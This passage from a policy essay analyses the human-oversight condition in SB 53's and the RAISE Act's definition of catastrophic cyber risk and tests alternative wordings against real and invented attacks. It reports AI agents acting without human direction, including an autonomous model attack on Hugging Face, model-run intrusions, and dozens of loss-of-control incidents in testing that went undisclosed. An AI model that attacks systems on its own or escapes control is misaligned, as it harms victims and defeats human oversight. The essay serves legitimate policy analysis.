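The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its cyber threshold by uplift, meaning whether a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale. The first version, in 2024, had one threshold for a model that could fully automate simple attacks on poorly protected organisations and another for a model that let an amateur carry out severe attacks.

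Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) mixes the two ideas. It lists outcomes such as the automated compromise of a well-protected company network, but it ranks a model's risk by how much the model would help someone cause one. Both companies wrote these documents before Newsom signed SB 53. The documents show how each company defines the danger, but its enforceable promises are in the framework it now publishes under the act.

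### When a framework goes further than the law

These broad categories matter because a large developer is liable for breaking its own framework. If a developer broke a promise to block human hackers, the attorney general could sue without proving that any attack would lack human oversight, unless a court accepted that such promises are not legally part of the framework.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how a case under SB 53 might begin. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). The model had reached OpenAI's "high" cyber threshold, and the group said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against a model going rogue that its own rules required. OpenAI said the group had misread the rules, but conceded that their wording was "ambiguous". The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised and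 whether it had done it, and nobody had to decide what counts as meaningful human oversight.

The Midas Project's complaint concerned safeguards against a model acting by itself, which fit the statutory definition fairly well. A complaint about safeguards against human hackers would be harder to win, though it would be stronger if the company had included those safeguards in its published SB 53 framework without marking them as optional. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it described developers as publicly accountable for "the commitments made in their frameworks", with monetary penalties if they fall short. That summary does not distinguish commitments about catastrophic risk from other commitments.

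Developers can limit their legal exposure by splitting their promises between documents. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and that its Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of its approach for the public. The company could argue that only the Frontier Governance Framework is enforceable under SB 53. A court would then have to compare the two, and OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that a promise about human-directed hacking was voluntary if it appeared in both.

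A developer can also change its promises. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). If a company removed human-directed attacks from its SB 53 framework, it would have to explain the change publicly. But if those attacks lie outside the statutory definition, neither law would require the company to put them back.

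## Arguments for keeping, rewording or removing the condition

A large developer that stopped assessing attacks by human hackers would probably break neither law if it updated its framework and those attacks fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators could close that gap by rewording or deleting the human oversight condition, but there has been little public argument about the condition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called SB 53 "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law because it lacks outside verification, minimum standards and emergency powers. The group noted that several companies had found people using their models for offensive cyberattacks. Yet it summarised the item containing the condition as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks" and did not object to the condition.

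Most arguments on both sides are therefore inferences from the statutory text and the known attacks. The people named below made related points, usually while discussing something else.

### Reasons to keep it

The best reason to keep the condition is that it singles out attacks that leave nobody to punish under criminal law. A ransomware gang that directs a model commits extortion, and the police can look for its members. No person intended the attack on Hugging Face, so there was probably nobody to charge with hacking, and only the developer could have prevented it. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan drew the same contrast in August 2026 when discussing liability.

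The contrast is weaker in practice. Prosecutors rarely reach people who work for a foreign government, as the operators in GTG-1002 apparently did. Criminal law also acts mainly after the damage, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act make developers look for dangers beforehand. Building nerve agents is also a crime, but the weapons item still covers a model that helps people do it. Civil law already reaches some attacks that nobody ordered. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI chose to test its models. His suit relies on consumer protection and nuisance law.

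Defenders of the condition can also argue that a developer should not answer for everything customers do with a general-purpose tool. The trade groups that objected to SB 53 in July 2025 came close to this argument when they said existing software could already help with a cyberattack. The ability to find software flaws helps a company's own security team as well as hackers, so a developer can't simply remove it from a model.

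But neither law makes a developer liable for a customer's crime. Both require it to assess, disclose and report, and both already exclude cases in which the model did not materially contribute. AEI's comparison of the state laws calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. If the duties are mostly about transparency, extending them to misuse burdens developers less than it would under a law that could block a model's release. Developers can fairly answer that a published framework is enforceable, so each extra subject adds promises over which the attorney general can sue.

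The condition may also limit reports to a small number of serious incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services has said that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, and Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year. But the harm threshold already excludes less serious incidents. None of the human-directed campaigns described so far is known to have come near 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, so deleting the condition would not have led to any more incident reports about them. Companies would instead have more work to do on their risk assessments, frameworks and transparency reports.

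### Reasons to change it

The main objection to the condition is that a victim's losses do not depend on whether a person was in charge. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two sceptics of AI doom who dismiss the idea that models act on their own motives still write that "software need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". People directed several of the worst compromises in Anthropic's 2026 report. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes one reporting system for both attacks by people who use AI and loss of control over autonomous systems.

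A legislator could reply that autonomy deserves special attention because people can follow only so many intrusions at once, while a model acting without them can attack as many targets as its computing power allows. That is a good reason to worry about autonomous attacks, but it doesn't fit well with a definition that counts only the harm from a single incident.

Token approval by a human might also take an attack outside the definition. The word "meaningful" should prevent this, and does under the decision-based reading. But until a court or regulator rules, a developer can rely on the broad reading when it chooses which risks to assess. Developers also decide how often their products ask for permission. Frequent requests protect honest users, but they would also give a developer more evidence of human oversight when a criminal used the product.

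The condition is also hard to prove, because the best evidence of what an operator understood is in the operator's own chats and notes. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. If the attorney general has to prove that nobody meaningfully oversaw an attack, missing records help the developer.

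In extreme cases the developer's logs may be enough to show that human oversight was absent, for example if they record hundreds of actions and no message from a user. For less obvious cases, legislators could leave the condition unchanged but require developers to keep logs for a fixed period, and presume that oversight was absent if the logs show no decision by a user during the steps that did the damage. Some developers would then report attacks that a person had supervised, but this is tolerable because California exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

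The definition covers expert help with a nerve agent but probably not expert help with a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, even if the attack kills as many people.

One possible justification for the difference is that security staff use help with hacking every day, while hardly anyone has a lawful need for help with nerve agents. A rule covering assistance with cyberattacks could lead a developer to treat much ordinary security work as a source of catastrophic risk. But this is a better reason to use different safeguards than to leave out assisted attacks altogether, and limiting the rule to "expert-level" assistance, as the weapons item does, would exclude most routine help.

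### Four alternatives tested on three attacks

Each alternative below would change the result for only some attacks. The test cases are GTG-1002 (in which people approved the main steps of each intrusion), the attack on Hugging Face, and an invented attack on a payroll company. In the invented case, an operator tells a frontier model to shut the company down and then takes no further part. The model decides how to get in, what to encrypt and when to stop, and the losses reach $2 billion.

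The table assumes that the laws were in force, that every model was a frontier model, and that a court used the decision-based reading of the present wording. "Inside" and "outside" refer to the definition of catastrophic risk, ignoring the size of the harm. Neither real attack is known to have caused enough damage to require a report on that ground.

| Option | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | Payroll company | What it would over-include |
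|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present wording | Outside | Inside, but too little harm to report | Inside and reportable | Little; the objections concern what it leaves out |
| "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition | Inside, but no known harm on the required scale | Inside, but too little harm to report | Inside and reportable | Minor help with a very costly attack |
| "Limited human intervention" | Probably inside, but no known harm on the required scale | Inside, but too little harm to report | Inside and reportable | Attacks in which a person made few but decisive choices |
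| The model did most of the work | Inside on Anthropic's estimate, but no known harm on the required scale | Inside, but too little harm to report | Inside and reportable | Attacks, and authorised tests, that a person supervised closely |
| Same definition, with reports of all loss-of-control incidents | Outside and not reportable | Reportable | Inside and reportable | Minor escapes during testing |
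| Same definition, with reports of serious misuse as well | Outside but reportable | Reportable | Inside and reportable | Small or failed attacks, unless the rule sets a threshold |

#### Restoring "conduct or assist"

Of the three rewordings, only the July 2025 one makes the attacker's behaviour irrelevant, so nobody would have to find out whether an operator read a message before approving it. It would also cover a model that supplies one vital piece of malicious code to a gang that does everything else by hand.

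A rewording that covered models that "assist" a cyberattack would go too far if "assist" meant any help at all. A gang might use a model to tidy up a script or translate a ransom note in an attack that cost $1 billion. The requirement of a material contribution should exclude the translation, but a developer could not be sure whether it excluded the script. Writing "provide expert-level assistance" instead would resolve most such cases, and courts would have to interpret that phrase for the weapons item anyway.

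#### Returning to "limited human intervention"

This wording would cover an attack that a person only watches, because watching is not intervening. It would probably also cover the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic described as carried out "without substantial human intervention", although the operators arguably intervened at every point that mattered.

But this rewording would replace one vague adjective with another. California's complaint against OpenAI describes AI agents as software that works "with limited human direction", as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) paraphrased it. By that description, almost any attack by an agent would meet the test. An attack in which a person closely directed the model throughout would still not meet it, however much damage it did.

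#### Asking whether the model did most of the work

A test based on the share of work is appealing because it gives a number. Anthropic put the model's share of GTG-1002 at 80% to 90%, well over half. But the work could be measured by time, number of actions or effort, and each measure gives a different figure. The dispute over Anthropic's estimate shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such figures. If attackers used several models, as in the 1,200-website campaign, a regulator would need records from each model's developer.

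The test also wrongly focuses on the share of the work done by the model, rather than on who controls the work or how much the model contributes to the harm. It would cover an authorised penetration test that went badly wrong even if a security engineer had read and approved every command, because the engineer did very little of the work. It would not cover a model that finds the one flaw that lets a gang into a bank, because the model may do only 5% of the work, even though it makes the whole attack possible.

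#### Widening the reports and keeping the definition

The simplest amendment would be to drop the requirement of death or injury from the loss-of-control entry in the list of critical safety incidents. The human oversight condition would not apply to that entry, because it is separate from the definition of catastrophic risk. This is the only option that would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face because of what happened, without an argument about deception.

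Requiring companies to report loss of control would produce many more reports. According to a complaint described by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Under such a rule, officials would have heard of more than 50 incidents that the public did not know about, some of them probably trivial. The term also needs refining. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, warned that loss of control, like cyber capability, has no agreed method of evaluation.

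A requirement to report loss of control would not cover GTG-1002, whose operators kept control of the model. Covering it would take a rule that also applied to serious misuse. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines "incident" broadly to include both events that caused harm and near misses. A law with that definition would cover GTG-1002 and nearly everything else in developers' threat reports, so it would need a minimum threshold, such as a successful intrusion into a hospital, bank or government agency. Limiting reports to models already on the market, as the proposed national security regime would, could miss attacks that start in internal testing.

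Wider reporting would also leave developers' duties before an attack unchanged. A developer would tell the state about attacks by human hackers after they happened, but neither law would require it to set a capability threshold or plan safeguards for such attacks. This is the option's main weakness, since the largest developers are the best source of information on how well their models can hack.

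If legislators mainly want officials to learn about escapes like the one at OpenAI, they can widen reporting and keep the condition. If they also want developers to prepare for human attackers, they need to change the conduct item, and "conduct or provide expert-level assistance in" a cyberattack seems the best wording. The sponsors of SB 53 should find this change easier to defend now than in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, and the condition excludes much of the evidence about the most common kind of attack.

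### Changes under way in California

The changes officials have proposed so far concern reporting and enforcement. On 18 September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered the state's Government Operations Agency to convene experts and recommend changes to California's AI safety laws within two months. According to Random Lengths News, he asked them to consider widening the definition of "critical safety incident" to cover losses of control like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face, placing independent verifiers inside AI companies, and creating a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order addressed the list of reportable incidents, where the problem with the Hugging Face attack lay, but did not address the definition of catastrophic risk.

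The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November and draws on advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists its main proposals as state safety standards, ongoing outside verification, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown orders and limits on AI that designs its own successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, compared with 72 hours in New York. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

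Neither account mentions a change to the human oversight condition, though a summary might leave out a proposal to reword one phrase. The condition would matter more if the proposals became law. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could halt a model on compelling evidence of "an imminent catastrophic threat" or a serious risk of losing human control, and that developers could challenge the order in court.

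A bill that let the state shut down models might well borrow SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk". If a gang then used a model to attack hospitals, the developer could argue that the gang's supervision took the attack outside the definition, and that nobody had lost control of the model because the gang still controlled it. The state might then be able to shut down a model acting alone but not one directed by criminals. Legislators could avoid this by writing a separate definition for the shutdown power. Independent verifiers could face the same problem if the law limited their tests to catastrophic risk.

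OpenAI's request to amend SB 53 does not address the condition either, because it concerns what a developer's own agents do in training and testing, not what customers do with them.

The proposals are not binding, and most need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) also reported support from safety advocates. Legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December 2026, and no account of the proposals mentions a bill that would alter the condition. A bill that Becerra signed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house passed it as an urgency measure.

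### Who can change the wording

California's legislature can change the condition with the governor's signature or by overriding a veto, and voters could change it through a ballot initiative. The Department of Technology's annual review will not address the condition, because the review is meant to keep up with technical change and covers only which models and companies SB 53 applies to. For example, efficiency gains could let developers train more dangerous models below the computing threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

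An earlier draft of SB 53, from July 2025, would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by rule, according to the California Assembly's analysis, but gave no such power over what counted as a cyberattack. SB 53's findings say that "additional legislation may be needed" if models from smaller companies become dangerous, according to AGORA's copy. The legislators expected to revisit which developers the law covers but made no similar provision for which cyberattacks it covers.

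New York's Department of Financial Services has more power. It could define "meaningful" by rule, and it could probably use its power over reporting to require reports of serious human-directed attacks. It can recommend that the legislature delete the condition but cannot delete it itself. The department could easily defend, as interpretation, a rule that approving a request without reading it does not count as meaningful oversight. If it adopted the protective reading, under which an attacker's direction never counts, a developer could argue that it had rewritten the law.

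Changing the condition in one state would not change it in the other. New York adopted California's definition in March 2026 largely to align the two laws, and if the definitions diverged, a developer subject to both would in practice have to follow the broader one. Regulators could also interpret the same wording differently. In Illinois, an emergency management agency administers the state's act in consultation with the attorney general, according to KPMG.

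Congress could override both state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that sought a uniform national AI policy and discouraged state regulation, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so SB 53 remains in force. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing as well, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing state efforts to regulate frontier AI. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports or shutdown mechanisms, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

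OpenAI has proposed writing the California and New York approach into federal law and then overriding state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that Congress could remove the state laws before a federal system was ready to replace them. Putting the condition in federal law would also make it harder to change. Americans for Responsible Innovation observed that amending a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the change, so it wants any federal act to let an agency adjust which incidents developers must report. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum, which would leave states free to go further.

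Wiener won election to the US House in November 2026 and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there. In February he said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, so he may have to decide whether a federal bill should keep the law's wording on cyberattacks.
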